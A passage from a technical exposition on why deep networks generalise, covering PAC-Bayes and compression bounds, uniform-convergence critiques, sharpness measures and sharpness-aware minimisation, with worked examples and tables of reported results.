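At σ = 0.01 the bound is vacuous, and at 0.03 it is still worse than random guessing on a two-class task. Tolerance alone is not enough, because the KL depends only on the ratio of distance to noise. A network that tolerates σ = 0.1 but lies at a distance of 100 also has a KL of 500,000. In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) therefore argue that sharpness can predict generalisation only when combined with the size of the weights.

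The KL term is a description length. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits, so 5,000 is about 7,200 bits, and the penalty then has almost the same formula as the one from counting networks. The reading of KL as a length comes from the "bits back" argument, in which the KL term is the extra length needed to encode the noisy weights with a code based on the prior. Takeishi (2026) restates the argument in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* and uses it to justify flat minima in models that combine scientific equations with a neural network, but warns that the benefit isn't guaranteed without further assumptions about the data and the architecture.

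### The first informative bounds for deep networks

Researchers applied PAC-Bayes bounds to shallow networks as early as 2002. According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), Dziugaite and Roy were the first to get a non-vacuous bound for deep networks. They divided the MNIST digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and trained six networks to near-perfect accuracy on the training images. They then searched for the noise distribution with the lowest bound, adjusting its centre and the noise level of each weight.

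Their prior was centred on the random starting weights. Its variance could not depend on the data, so they chose a list of candidate variances in advance and made the bound hold for all of them. For a variance of 0.01, this adds only about 11 to a KL term of several thousand.

| Network | Weights | Test error, trained network | Test error, noisy copies | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
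| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | Vacuous |

The first two rows have the lowest and highest bounds of the six. Both are about five or six times the actual error of the noisy copies, but a fivefold increase in the number of weights raised the bound by only six percentage points. Dziugaite and Roy used a tighter form of the bound, which limits the divergence between the two error rates. The square-root form would have given about 24% for the first network.

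The random labels are the more informative test because they show that the bound can separate a network that generalises from one that doesn't, using only the training data. The network that memorised the random labels has a KL term 39 times as large as its counterpart's, and the penalty alone is 1.35. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, object that a numerical search of this kind gives little insight into which properties of the network are responsible for generalisation.

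### From noisy copies to the trained network

Dziugaite and Roy's guarantee covers the average noisy copy, not the trained network itself. Neyshabur and colleagues use the margin to get from one to the other. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise moves every output score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. They discard the noise samples that fail this condition, which at most doubles the KL term and adds a small constant. For the remaining samples, the difference between any two scores changes by less than γ/2, and two things follow:

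- If the trained network gets an example wrong, the noisy copy's margin on it is below γ/2.
- If the trained network has a margin above γ on an example, the noisy copy's margin is above γ/2.

The first fact means that the trained network's true error is at most the rate at which its noisy copies have margins below γ/2 on new data. The PAC-Bayes bound limits this rate to the same rate on the training data plus the penalty. By the second fact, the rate on the training data is at most the share of training examples on which the trained network's margin is γ or less. The trained network's true error is therefore at most that share plus the penalty, and this bound is tighter when the network's margins are large.

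It remains to find how much noise keeps the scores within γ/4. Let Wᵢ be the weight matrix of layer i, Uᵢ the noise added to it, and ‖·‖ the *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. For a ReLU network with d layers and inputs no longer than B, Neyshabur and colleagues prove that if ‖Uᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖/d in every layer, then

change in output ≤ e·B·∏‖Wᵢ‖·Σ(‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖)

where e is about 2.718. The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most (1 + 1/d)‖Wᵢ‖, and adds a new error of at most ‖Uᵢ‖ times the length of its input. Over d layers, the factors of 1 + 1/d multiply to at most e. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), raising both weights by 0.1 changes the output by 0.21, and the formula allows up to 0.54.

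They then take the largest σ that satisfies the condition and put it into the KL term, with a prior centred on zero. Leaving out a small logarithmic term, the penalty is of the order of

√( B²·d²·h·ln(dh)·∏‖Wᵢ‖²·Σ(‖Wᵢ‖²_F/‖Wᵢ‖²) / (γ²n) )

where h is the width of the layers and ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling whole layers leaves this expression unchanged, because the proof first balances the layers so that all have the same spectral norm. The bound therefore survives the rescaling objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against plain sharpness.

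The bound is very loose, however. The quantity B·∏‖Wᵢ‖ is the longest output the network could produce, and real outputs are much shorter. If each of ten layers stretches its input by half the maximum factor, the output is about a thousandth of the maximum length, and the squared ratio of maximum to margin is around a million. The constants in the proof are also large. For three layers of 600 units and 50,000 training examples, they give a penalty of about 200 even in the most favourable case, where the margin equals the longest possible output and each layer responds to only one direction of its input. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bounds are much tighter.

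### Noise that differs by direction

Part of the looseness comes from using the same noise level in every direction, because the most sensitive direction then limits all the others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the noise vary. They first choose a *sensitivity matrix* A, such that a weight change u moves no output score by more than the length of Au. They then look for the noise covariance σ²R that makes the KL term small. By minimising an upper limit on that term, they arrive at

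R = (I + (16κ‖w‖²/γ²)·AᵀA)⁻¹, with κ ≈ 4.05

The noise is small in directions that strongly affect the output and stays at full strength in directions that don't affect it. At (1, 1), the output of the two-weight network rises equally fast with either weight. If A consists of these two slopes and γ = 1, noise that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount keeps its full variance, while noise that moves both weights equally in the same direction keeps 0.4% of it.

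The gain depends on the choice of A. If A treats all directions within a layer alike, the factor h·ln(dh) in the earlier bound becomes h², which is worse for wide networks. If A covers only K directions per layer, where K is the number of classes, the factor becomes K. For ten layers of 1,000 units and ten classes, that would make the penalty about thirty times smaller than in the earlier bound, ignoring constants. Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026) extend the same idea to networks that classify graphs under adversarial attack in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*.

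But the proof for K directions uses a first-order approximation, which holds only for small noise. In the two-weight network, adding t to one weight and subtracting it from the other has no first-order effect, yet it changes the output by −t², which brings the output to zero at t = 1. The K directions also generally differ between inputs, while the noise condition must hold for every input. The thirtyfold gain is therefore less secure than the bound it improves on. Yi and colleagues compare formulas and give no numerical bounds for trained networks in their main text.

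### Networks that damp noise can be compressed

Arora and colleagues address another source of looseness. Using the product of spectral norms assumes that every layer amplifies errors as much as it can, and they tested whether real layers do. They added Gaussian noise, with 10% of the signal's length, to the input of one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The relative error shrank rapidly as the signal passed through the later layers.

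This happens because noise spreads evenly over all directions, while the signal lines up with the directions that a layer amplifies. Suppose a layer with 100 inputs stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the other 99 unchanged. If the signal lies along the stretched direction and the noise is 10% as long as the signal, the signal becomes ten times as long while the noise grows by only about 40%, so the noise falls to about 1.4% of the signal's length.

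Damping makes compression possible. Replacing a layer with one that has fewer parameters introduces an error into its output. Arora and colleagues designed their compression method so that this error resembles Gaussian noise, which the later layers damp. The more they damp it, the fewer parameters the replacement needs.

A linear classifier shows how a margin alone can allow compression. If the weight vector and the inputs have length 1 and the margin is γ, we can compress the classifier by keeping each weight cᵢ with probability 8cᵢ²/γ², setting the survivors to γ²/(8cᵢ), and deleting the rest. Each weight then equals its original value on average, and about 8/γ² weights survive, which is 800 for a margin of 0.1, however many there were originally. The random error in the score has a standard deviation of at most 0.35γ, so the chance that it reverses a given prediction is at most one in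 eight. Arora and colleagues reduce this chance further by applying a random transformation to the inputs, fixed before anyone sees the data.

The guarantee for the compressed network follows from the counting argument. If the network has q parameters with r possible values each, there are r^q such networks, so the description length is q·log₂ r bits. If its scores stay within γ/2 of the original's on the training data, the compressed network can misclassify only training examples on which the original's margin was at most γ. Its true error is at most the share of such examples plus the penalty. For 50,000 examples and 16 possible values per parameter, the penalty is 0.17 for 1,000 parameters, 0.53 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million.

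Arora and colleagues report that their bounds are orders of magnitude better than earlier ones and better than a count of the original parameters. Beating the parameter count is easy, though, because VGG-19 has many millions of weights. With 50,000 training images, the penalty falls below 1 only if the compressed network fits into about 144,000 bits, or 36,000 four-bit parameters.

The same calculation can give a smaller penalty for large language models because they have far more training data, but the result depends on what counts as one example. Suppose a model has a billion weights, stored in four bits each, and a trillion tokens of training text. If every token were an independent example, the penalty on the error rate for predicting the next token would be 0.04. But tokens in the same document depend on one another, and the derivation requires independent examples. If documents average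 1,000 tokens and each counts as one example, the penalty is 1.2, which makes the guarantee vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. A useful guarantee for such a model needs either stronger compression or a theorem that allows for dependence between tokens.

### A guarantee for the wrong network

The guarantee in Arora and colleagues' theorem applies only to the compressed network. The original network could agree with the compressed one on every training image, and so meet all the theorem's conditions, but be wrong on every other image. Only the compressed network would then generalise. Arora and colleagues point out that standard PAC-Bayes bounds have the same limitation, since they apply to copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

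Both gaps have a remedy. For PAC-Bayes bounds, the margin argument works if the scores are stable on every possible input, not only on the training data. For compression, *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extends Arora and colleagues' bounds to the original network. This answers the objection in principle, but the resulting bound may still be too large to be useful.

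### Looseness and the effect of more data

Test data give a much better estimate of test error than the bounds do. With 10,000 held-out images, Dziugaite and Roy could measure the trained networks' error rates to within about half a percentage point, whereas their bounds exceeded the noisy copies' error by 13 to 19 points. Arora and colleagues accept that held-out data settle whether a network generalises, but they hope to use the theory to identify which properties make it do so. A loose bound can still help with that, provided that it rises and falls with the actual error.

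Norm-based bounds can fail this test too. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that such bounds can increase as the training set grows, although more data normally reduces test error. The formula of Neyshabur and colleagues divides a term made up of norms and margins by n, the number of training examples, so the bound increases if the norms grow quickly enough to make that term grow faster than n. This is a more serious problem than a large constant, because a bound that increases with more data can't explain why the error falls.

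Nagarajan and Kolter also question the use of uniform convergence to prove such bounds. *Uniform convergence* means that, for almost every training set, training error and true error are close for all the networks in some set at once. A smaller set gives a better bound. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples with linear classifiers and neural networks in which even the best possible choice of set fails. The set contained only classifiers that gradient descent produces, all with a true error below a small ε, but the bound on the gap between training error and true error was still above 1 − ε.

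A linear classifier can illustrate the problem. Suppose each input contains a signal that reveals its class and a long list of random numbers. The classifier learns the signal but also memorises the random numbers in the training set. On a training example, the signal adds 1 to the margin and the memorised numbers add 10. On a new example, the random numbers are unrelated to the memorised ones and add roughly nothing, so the margin is about 1 and the answer is right. Reversing the sign of every random number in the training set gives a mirrored set that is just as likely to occur, but the classifier's margin on it is 1 − 10 = −9, so it gets every example wrong. For almost every training set, there is therefore a classifier (the one trained on the mirror image) that does well on new data and fails completely on that set. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for this pairing too, even though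 training never produces it.

This doesn't contradict the classical theory, in which uniform convergence is necessary for a problem to be learnable. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability concerns all possible data distributions, while the puzzle about deep networks concerns a particular algorithm on particular data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a longer treatment of the same results, concedes that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which is common in practice. Arora and colleagues argue that compression avoids part of the problem, because only the small set of compressed networks needs uniform convergence. Dziugaite and Roy's 16% also remains a valid guarantee for noisy copies of a real network, despite the constructed examples. Those examples do show that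 uniform convergence can't explain generalisation in every case.

### An estimate instead of a bound

Shoham and colleagues avoid worst-case reasoning by estimating the generalisation gap directly. For a fixed network and a large number n of training examples, a classical result gives the average gap in loss as tr(CH⁻¹)/n, where H is the Hessian and C is the covariance of single-example gradients, both including weight decay. The trace equals the soft rank if the network is calibrated and its errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Each direction whose curvature exceeds the strength of the weight decay then adds about 1/n to the gap, and flat directions add almost nothing. The gap for the two-weight network is about 1/n.

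This is the most direct link between flatness and generalisation, but it relies on strong assumptions. The formula applies in the limit of unlimited data, whereas large image classifiers often have more weights than training examples. If the network isn't calibrated, the soft rank must also be multiplied by tr(C)/tr(H). Shoham and colleagues show that this ratio can't be estimated from an overfitted network's training data, because it tends to zero on that data, while confident mistakes on new data can make it arbitrarily large.

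## Do networks with low sensitivity generalise better in practice?

Researchers have made three different claims about flatness and generalisation. The first is that, among trained networks, flatness correlates with better performance on new data. The second is that flatness causes this improvement. The third is that training methods designed to find flat networks improve test accuracy. Each can be true without the others. For instance, longer training might both flatten a network and improve its performance, and a method designed to find flat networks might help for reasons unrelated to flatness.

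### Large batches and sharp minima

The question drew wide attention after a study of batch size, the number of training examples used for each weight update. Large batches let developers spread the work over more processors, but practitioners had noticed that they often reduce test accuracy. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training data. They used Adam for both, trained until the loss stopped improving, and repeated each run five times from different random initial weights.

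Sharpness here is the rise in training loss from the trained weights to the highest loss found in a search of a small box around them. The figures below give this rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
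| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

In all six cases the large-batch network was sharper and less accurate, but a larger difference in sharpness did not always come with a larger difference in accuracy. On MNIST, the large-batch network was 167 times as sharp and 0.2 percentage points less accurate, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network was only nine times as sharp but 3.1 points less accurate. The rescaling objection also applies to this measure, because the width of the box depends on each weight's size plus 1.

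Batch size affects the number of weight updates as well as sharpness. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a batch of 256 gives about 195 updates per pass through the data, and a batch of 5,000 gives ten. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later experiments that traced the accuracy lost with large batches to the smaller number of updates, and recovered all of it by adjusting that number. With a suitable learning rate schedule, batches of up to 8,192 images caused no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small batches also move the weights further from their starting point, which Keskar and colleagues had mentioned briefly. These findings don't rule out an effect of flatness, because the extra updates may themselves lead to flatter minima. But the batch-size experiments can't separate that effect from the effects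 of making more updates or moving the weights further.

### Comparisons across thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues varied seven features of training and design: batch size, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser, depth, width and dropout (switching off random units during training). They tried three values of each and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

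They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is an average over every pair of networks. A pair counts +1 if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. Guessing gives 0, and a τ of 0.5 means the measure ranks 75% of pairs correctly. The first column of figures in the table covers all pairs, and the other columns cover only pairs of networks that differ in a single feature.

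| Measure | All | Batch size | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Weight decay | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, sized per weight | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Worst-case, one size for all weights | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.36 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Random noise, sized per weight | 0.37 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Random noise, one size for all weights | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.09 |
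| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.26 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.07 | −0.24 |

The best sharpness measure ranked about 74% of pairs correctly and was the only one of the four perturbation measures with a positive τ for every feature. The other three had a negative τ for dropout, because they tended to rate networks with more dropout as sharper even though more dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap. The bound from spectral norms did worse than guessing throughout.

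A high τ can still be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure based only on a network's depth, with guesses between networks of equal depth, would score 0.36 over all pairs. They therefore tested how much a measure reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the smaller gap when up to two of the seven features are already known. In the least favourable case, the best sharpness measure removed 5.4% of the remaining uncertainty, while knowing the true gaps with a random error of two percentage points removed 16%. Sharpness therefore carried a little information beyond the training settings.

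Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging measures by their average performance. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, with ten networks per setting. For each of 24 measures, they recorded how often it wrongly predicted which network had the smaller generalisation gap, leaving out comparisons where the difference in gap was within the noise. They then judged each measure by the pair of settings on which it did worst.

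Each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time. One PAC-Bayes flatness measure did well when depth went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all of its failures on depth came from CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, some measures were reliable in 90% of comparisons. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference in generalisation gap larger than the noise.

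This standard is severe, because one bad comparison among thousands is enough for a measure to fail. It suits Dziugaite and colleagues' aim of judging measures as explanations. A measure that is usually right can still help someone choose between networks, and the PAC-Bayes flatness measures did well on average in their experiments too.

### Newer networks and newer measures

The correlation was weaker in larger networks. According to Zhang and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found little or no correlation between adaptive sharpness and generalisation on larger datasets and modern architectures, including transformers. Adaptive sharpness adjusts for the size of each weight, so the rescaling objection can't explain that result. Shoham and colleagues report that in some of those experiments the largest Hessian eigenvalue correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, meaning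 that sharper networks generalised better.

Two recent papers use different measures of sensitivity. Shoham and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the number of training examples (5,000 to 20,000), weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They trained every network for 200,000 steps rather than stopping at a common loss. They replaced the Hessian with Fisher information from the training data and found a τ of 0.84 for the soft rank (about 92% of pairs ranked correctly), 0.28 for the trace (about 64%) and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue (about 54%).

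Shoham and colleagues' figure of 0.84 isn't comparable with the much lower 0.48, the highest figure for all pairs in Jiang and colleagues' table. The 0.84 appears to pool datasets and training-set sizes, and a measure can correlate better because it varies between datasets, just as it can when it varies with depth. The soft rank's formula also includes the weight decay strength. Breaking the results down by these features would show how much of the correlation remains. Shoham and colleagues also find that the soft rank predicts less well as overfitting increases, and large networks often overfit heavily.

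Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi sharpness on two residual networks (ResNet18 and ResNet34) and a small vision transformer. They varied learning rate, optimiser and weight decay, compared networks only within one architecture, and measured sharpness on unaltered training images. Rényi sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap in loss more strongly than the trace, the Fisher–Rao norm, adaptive sharpness and a PAC-Bayes measure did. Their tally of layer-by-layer results covers 60 networks across six combinations of architecture and data, so each correlation may rest on only about ten networks. The result is promising, but they used the best Rényi order for each case, so it needs a test with the order fixed in advance.

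The evidence that networks with low sensitivity generalise better is strongest for small convolutional networks that reach the same training loss. No measure of sensitivity has yet been shown to correlate with generalisation across modern architectures.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the correlation into a training method. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss, by minimising

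max L(w + u) + λ‖w‖², over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ ρ

where L is the training loss and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Their motivation is a bound. With high probability, the loss on new data is at most the first term plus a function that increases with ‖w‖²/ρ². The first term equals the training loss plus worst-case sharpness. The added function plays the part of the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound, and Foret and colleagues replace it with ordinary weight decay because its exact form depends on details of the proof.

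Finding the true maximum at every update would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one step uphill. The two-weight network shows the procedure. Suppose its weights are (2, 0.6) and the target is 1, so that the output is 1.2 and the loss is 0.02. With ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one update goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights, which is (0.12, 0.40). In a real network, this uses one batch of examples.
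2. Move a distance ρ along the gradient, to (2.029, 0.696). This is the ascent step, and it raises the loss to 0.085.
3. Compute the gradient at these perturbed weights, which is (0.286, 0.835).
4. Return to (2, 0.6) and take a normal training step with the gradient from step 3. The new weights are (1.971, 0.517).

Ordinary training would use the gradient from step 1 and arrive at (1.988, 0.560). Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss, but the curve is flattest at (1, 1), where the Hessian trace, w₁² + w₂², is lowest. With very small steps, ordinary training never changes w₁² − w₂², so it can't approach (1, 1) from an unbalanced start. The SAM step reduces w₁² − w₂² from 3.640 to 3.619, while the ordinary step reduces it only to 3.639. Over many updates, SAM drifts towards (1, 1). This doesn't improve generalisation here, because the network computes the same function at every point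 on the curve.

Each update needs two gradients, so SAM takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. The exact gradient of the SAM objective also includes a term for how the ascent step changes with the weights. Foret and colleagues drop this term for speed, and including it made the results worse in an initial experiment.

To keep the comparison fair, they let ordinary training run for up to twice as many passes through the data and reported its best result. They chose ρ from six values using 10% of the training data and ran every configuration five times. The table gives test error for some of the networks. Basic augmentation means training on flipped and shifted copies of the images, and AutoAugment adds a wider range of alterations.

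| Network and augmentation | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 200 passes, basic | 3.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| WideResNet, 1,800 passes, AutoAugment | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| Shake-Shake, AutoAugment | 1.9% | 1.6% | 14.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet, basic | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |

In one set of CIFAR experiments, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) reduced the error in every configuration, including networks that already had strong regularisation. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues also found that SAM improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 72.6% to 74.9% for a 56-layer residual network and from 88.3% to 89.4% for a pretrained vision transformer. Their comparison favours SAM because they gave each method the same number of passes through the data, and SAM uses more computation per pass. Their own variant,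 which penalises an estimate of Rényi sharpness, reached 75.7% and 89.6% on the same two networks.

Similar evidence exists for language models, although the gains are small. Developers often adapt a large model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds to them the product of two small trained matrices. Perturbing both matrices at once, as plain SAM would, doesn't reproduce the worst perturbation of the full weights. *EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the perturbation for the full weights and transfers it to one of the matrices. It also reuses a running average of earlier perturbations, so each update needs only one gradient. With RoBERTa-large, the method beat LoRA by 1.0% and full fine-tuning by 0.5% on average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

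The practical claim therefore has the best support of the three. SAM and related methods usually improve test accuracy, most clearly for image classifiers trained from scratch.

### Sharper networks that do better

If SAM works by finding flatter networks, the networks it produces should be flatter. Mason-Williams and colleagues checked this with two measures that don't change when layers are rescaled, with higher values meaning sharper networks. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 in six ways, ten times each. The runs in each matched set had the same starting weights, data order, optimiser, learning rate schedule and number of passes through the data. The training accuracies below are calculated from the reported test accuracies and the gaps between training and test accuracy.

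| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 100% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

Each increase in test accuracy comes with an increase in sharpness on both measures, the opposite of what the flatness hypothesis predicts. The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, weight decay alone made the networks sharper and slightly less accurate. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SAM alone lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43 and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%, as the hypothesis predicts.

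Training loss probably explains part of the reversal. When a classifier is almost certain of the right answer, cross-entropy loss is nearly flat as a function of the scores. With two classes, its curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the right class. An example with a loss of 0.01 has about 100 times the curvature of one with a loss of 0.0001. Unregularised ResNet18 networks in this study reached a training loss of about 0.0001. The augmented networks fitted the original images less completely, so they would look sharper even if they were no more sensitive in any other way. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping training at a fixed loss, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the number of passes through the data.

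The unregularised baseline is also weak. Its 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below what developers get with standard augmentation, so the largest contrast in the table is with a network that few people would use. Flatter networks tended to have smaller generalisation gaps among the unregularised networks, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. A correlation can thus hold within one training method but disappear or reverse in results pooled from several.

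A smaller experiment avoids the problem of a weak baseline. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate two concentric rings of points, then moved the rings closer together and trained again, with 100 random starts for each spacing. Every network classified every training and test point correctly, but sharpness rose on both measures as the gap between the rings shrank. A sharp network can therefore generalise perfectly when the task requires a tight boundary between classes.

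Memorising random labels also makes networks sharper. When the same team replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, relative flatness, which is higher for sharper networks, rose from 34 to 47, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Augmentation made the networks sharper too, but it improves generalisation, whereas random labels ruin it. A difference in sharpness is therefore little help in predicting which of two networks generalises better unless we also know what caused it.

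Sharpness also didn't consistently track accuracy when SAM's radius, ρ, changed. At ρ = 0.0025, the networks were flatter than the unregularised ones and slightly more accurate, at 73.3%. At ρ = 0.25, they were far sharper and reached 83.5%. At ρ = 0.5, they were about as sharp as at ρ = 0.25, but accuracy fell to 62.9%.

### Is flatness the cause?

Because of the rescaling objection, the causal claim has to be about either a measure that rescaling doesn't affect or the flatness of the networks that training actually finds. Wen and colleagues (2023) examined the second possibility. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, flatness provably implies generalisation in some settings, but in others some of the flattest networks that fit the data fail to generalise. SAM still finds a network that generalises in some of those other settings, so its success there can't come from flatness alone.

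The flattest network that fits the training data can generalise worse than a sharper one. Two copies of the two-weight network side by side have output v₁·relu(u₁x₁) + v₂·relu(u₂x₂). Suppose the target always equals x₁, and the only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. One network that fits it uses only x₁, with u₁ = v₁ = 1 and the other weights zero. Another uses only x₂, with u₂ = v₂ = √2 and the other weights zero. The Hessian trace is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, which is the lowest value for any network of this form that fits the example. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the sharper network correctly outputs 1, but the flattest outputs 0. The relative flatness of the output layer is 1 for both, so it does not predict which one generalises better.

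Training experiments also suggest that something besides low sharpness contributes to generalisation. Keskar and colleagues found that data augmentation and adversarial training both narrowed the accuracy gap between large-batch and small-batch training, but the large-batch networks remained relatively sharp. Foret and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) works better when each processor computes its own ascent step from its share of the batch. Low worst-case sharpness of the average training loss does not alone obviously explain why many separate perturbations would work better than a single shared one.

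The best evidence that low sensitivity helps cause generalisation comes from experiments on grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues (2025), who prevented relative flatness from improving during training and found that this hindered the move from memorising to generalising. This is more direct evidence than a correlation, but grokking is an unusual kind of training, and the constraint may have obstructed other changes as well.

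Experiments that change flatness all have difficulty isolating its effect. Changing flatness can improve test accuracy only by changing the function a network computes, which may also change the margins, the training loss and the inputs the network relies on. Jiang and colleagues add that ordinary training already favours some networks over others in ways that nobody can switch off. If a sharpness penalty fails to help, it may be because training was already reducing sharpness without it.

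## How far can a change to the weights move the output?

Flatness concerns the average loss, but a classifier's answer to a single input changes only when its margin falls below zero. Tsai and colleagues therefore calculate a limit on how far the gap between two class scores can move when every weight in a layer can change by up to ε. If a network's margin on an input exceeds that limit, no such change can alter its answer.

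### Following an error through the layers

The argument applies to a network without biases whose activation function, like ReLU, never outputs a negative number or enlarges the difference between two inputs. Suppose only the weights of one hidden layer change.

1. A unit in that layer multiplies each incoming signal by a weight and adds up the products. If each weight moves by at most ε, the result moves by at most ε times the summed size of the incoming signals.
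2. ReLU passes this error on without enlarging it.
3. A unit in the next layer receives an error of at most this size from each of its inputs. Its own result moves by at most that error times the summed size of its weights. These weights form one row of the layer's matrix, so the largest row sum limits the error for the whole layer. Every later hidden layer multiplies the error in the same way.
4. The gap between two class scores depends on the difference between two rows of the last matrix. It moves by at most the error times the summed size of that difference.

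The bound is therefore

change in margin ≤ ε × (input sum) × (product of later row sums) × (last-layer row difference)

If the last layer's weights change, one class's weights can each rise by ε while the other's fall by ε, so the gap between the two classes' outputs can change by at most 2ε times the sum of the layer's inputs.

For example, if ε = 0.01 and the input sum is 2, each unit in the changed layer moves by at most 0.02. One later layer with a row sum of 2 raises this bound to 0.04, and a last-layer row difference of 3 raises it to 0.12.

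Not all of the paper's formulas match this derivation. The paper writes ‖W‖₁,∞ for the largest column sum of a matrix and ‖Wᵀ‖₁,∞ for the largest row sum. The single-layer theorem and the proofs correctly use row sums, but the general formula for one layer's error, which the theorems on several layers rely on, omits the transpose and so uses column sums.

Using column sums instead of row sums can make the limit too small. Suppose an input of 1 feeds two units through weights of 1, and both units feed a third through weights of 1. Raising the first two weights by 0.01 raises the third unit's signal by 0.02. The row sum of 2 gives a limit of 0.02, but the largest column sum is 1, which gives a limit of only 0.01. Column sums are valid earlier in the network, where they limit how much a layer can increase the summed size of its signals.

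### Changing every layer at once

When the weights in every layer change, the bound adds one contribution from each layer. Changes in earlier layers also alter the signals entering later ones, so the calculation needs the largest possible sum of those signals. Tsai and colleagues calculate this sum by adding ε to every weight after the first layer and moving each first-layer weight in the direction that increases its product with the input.

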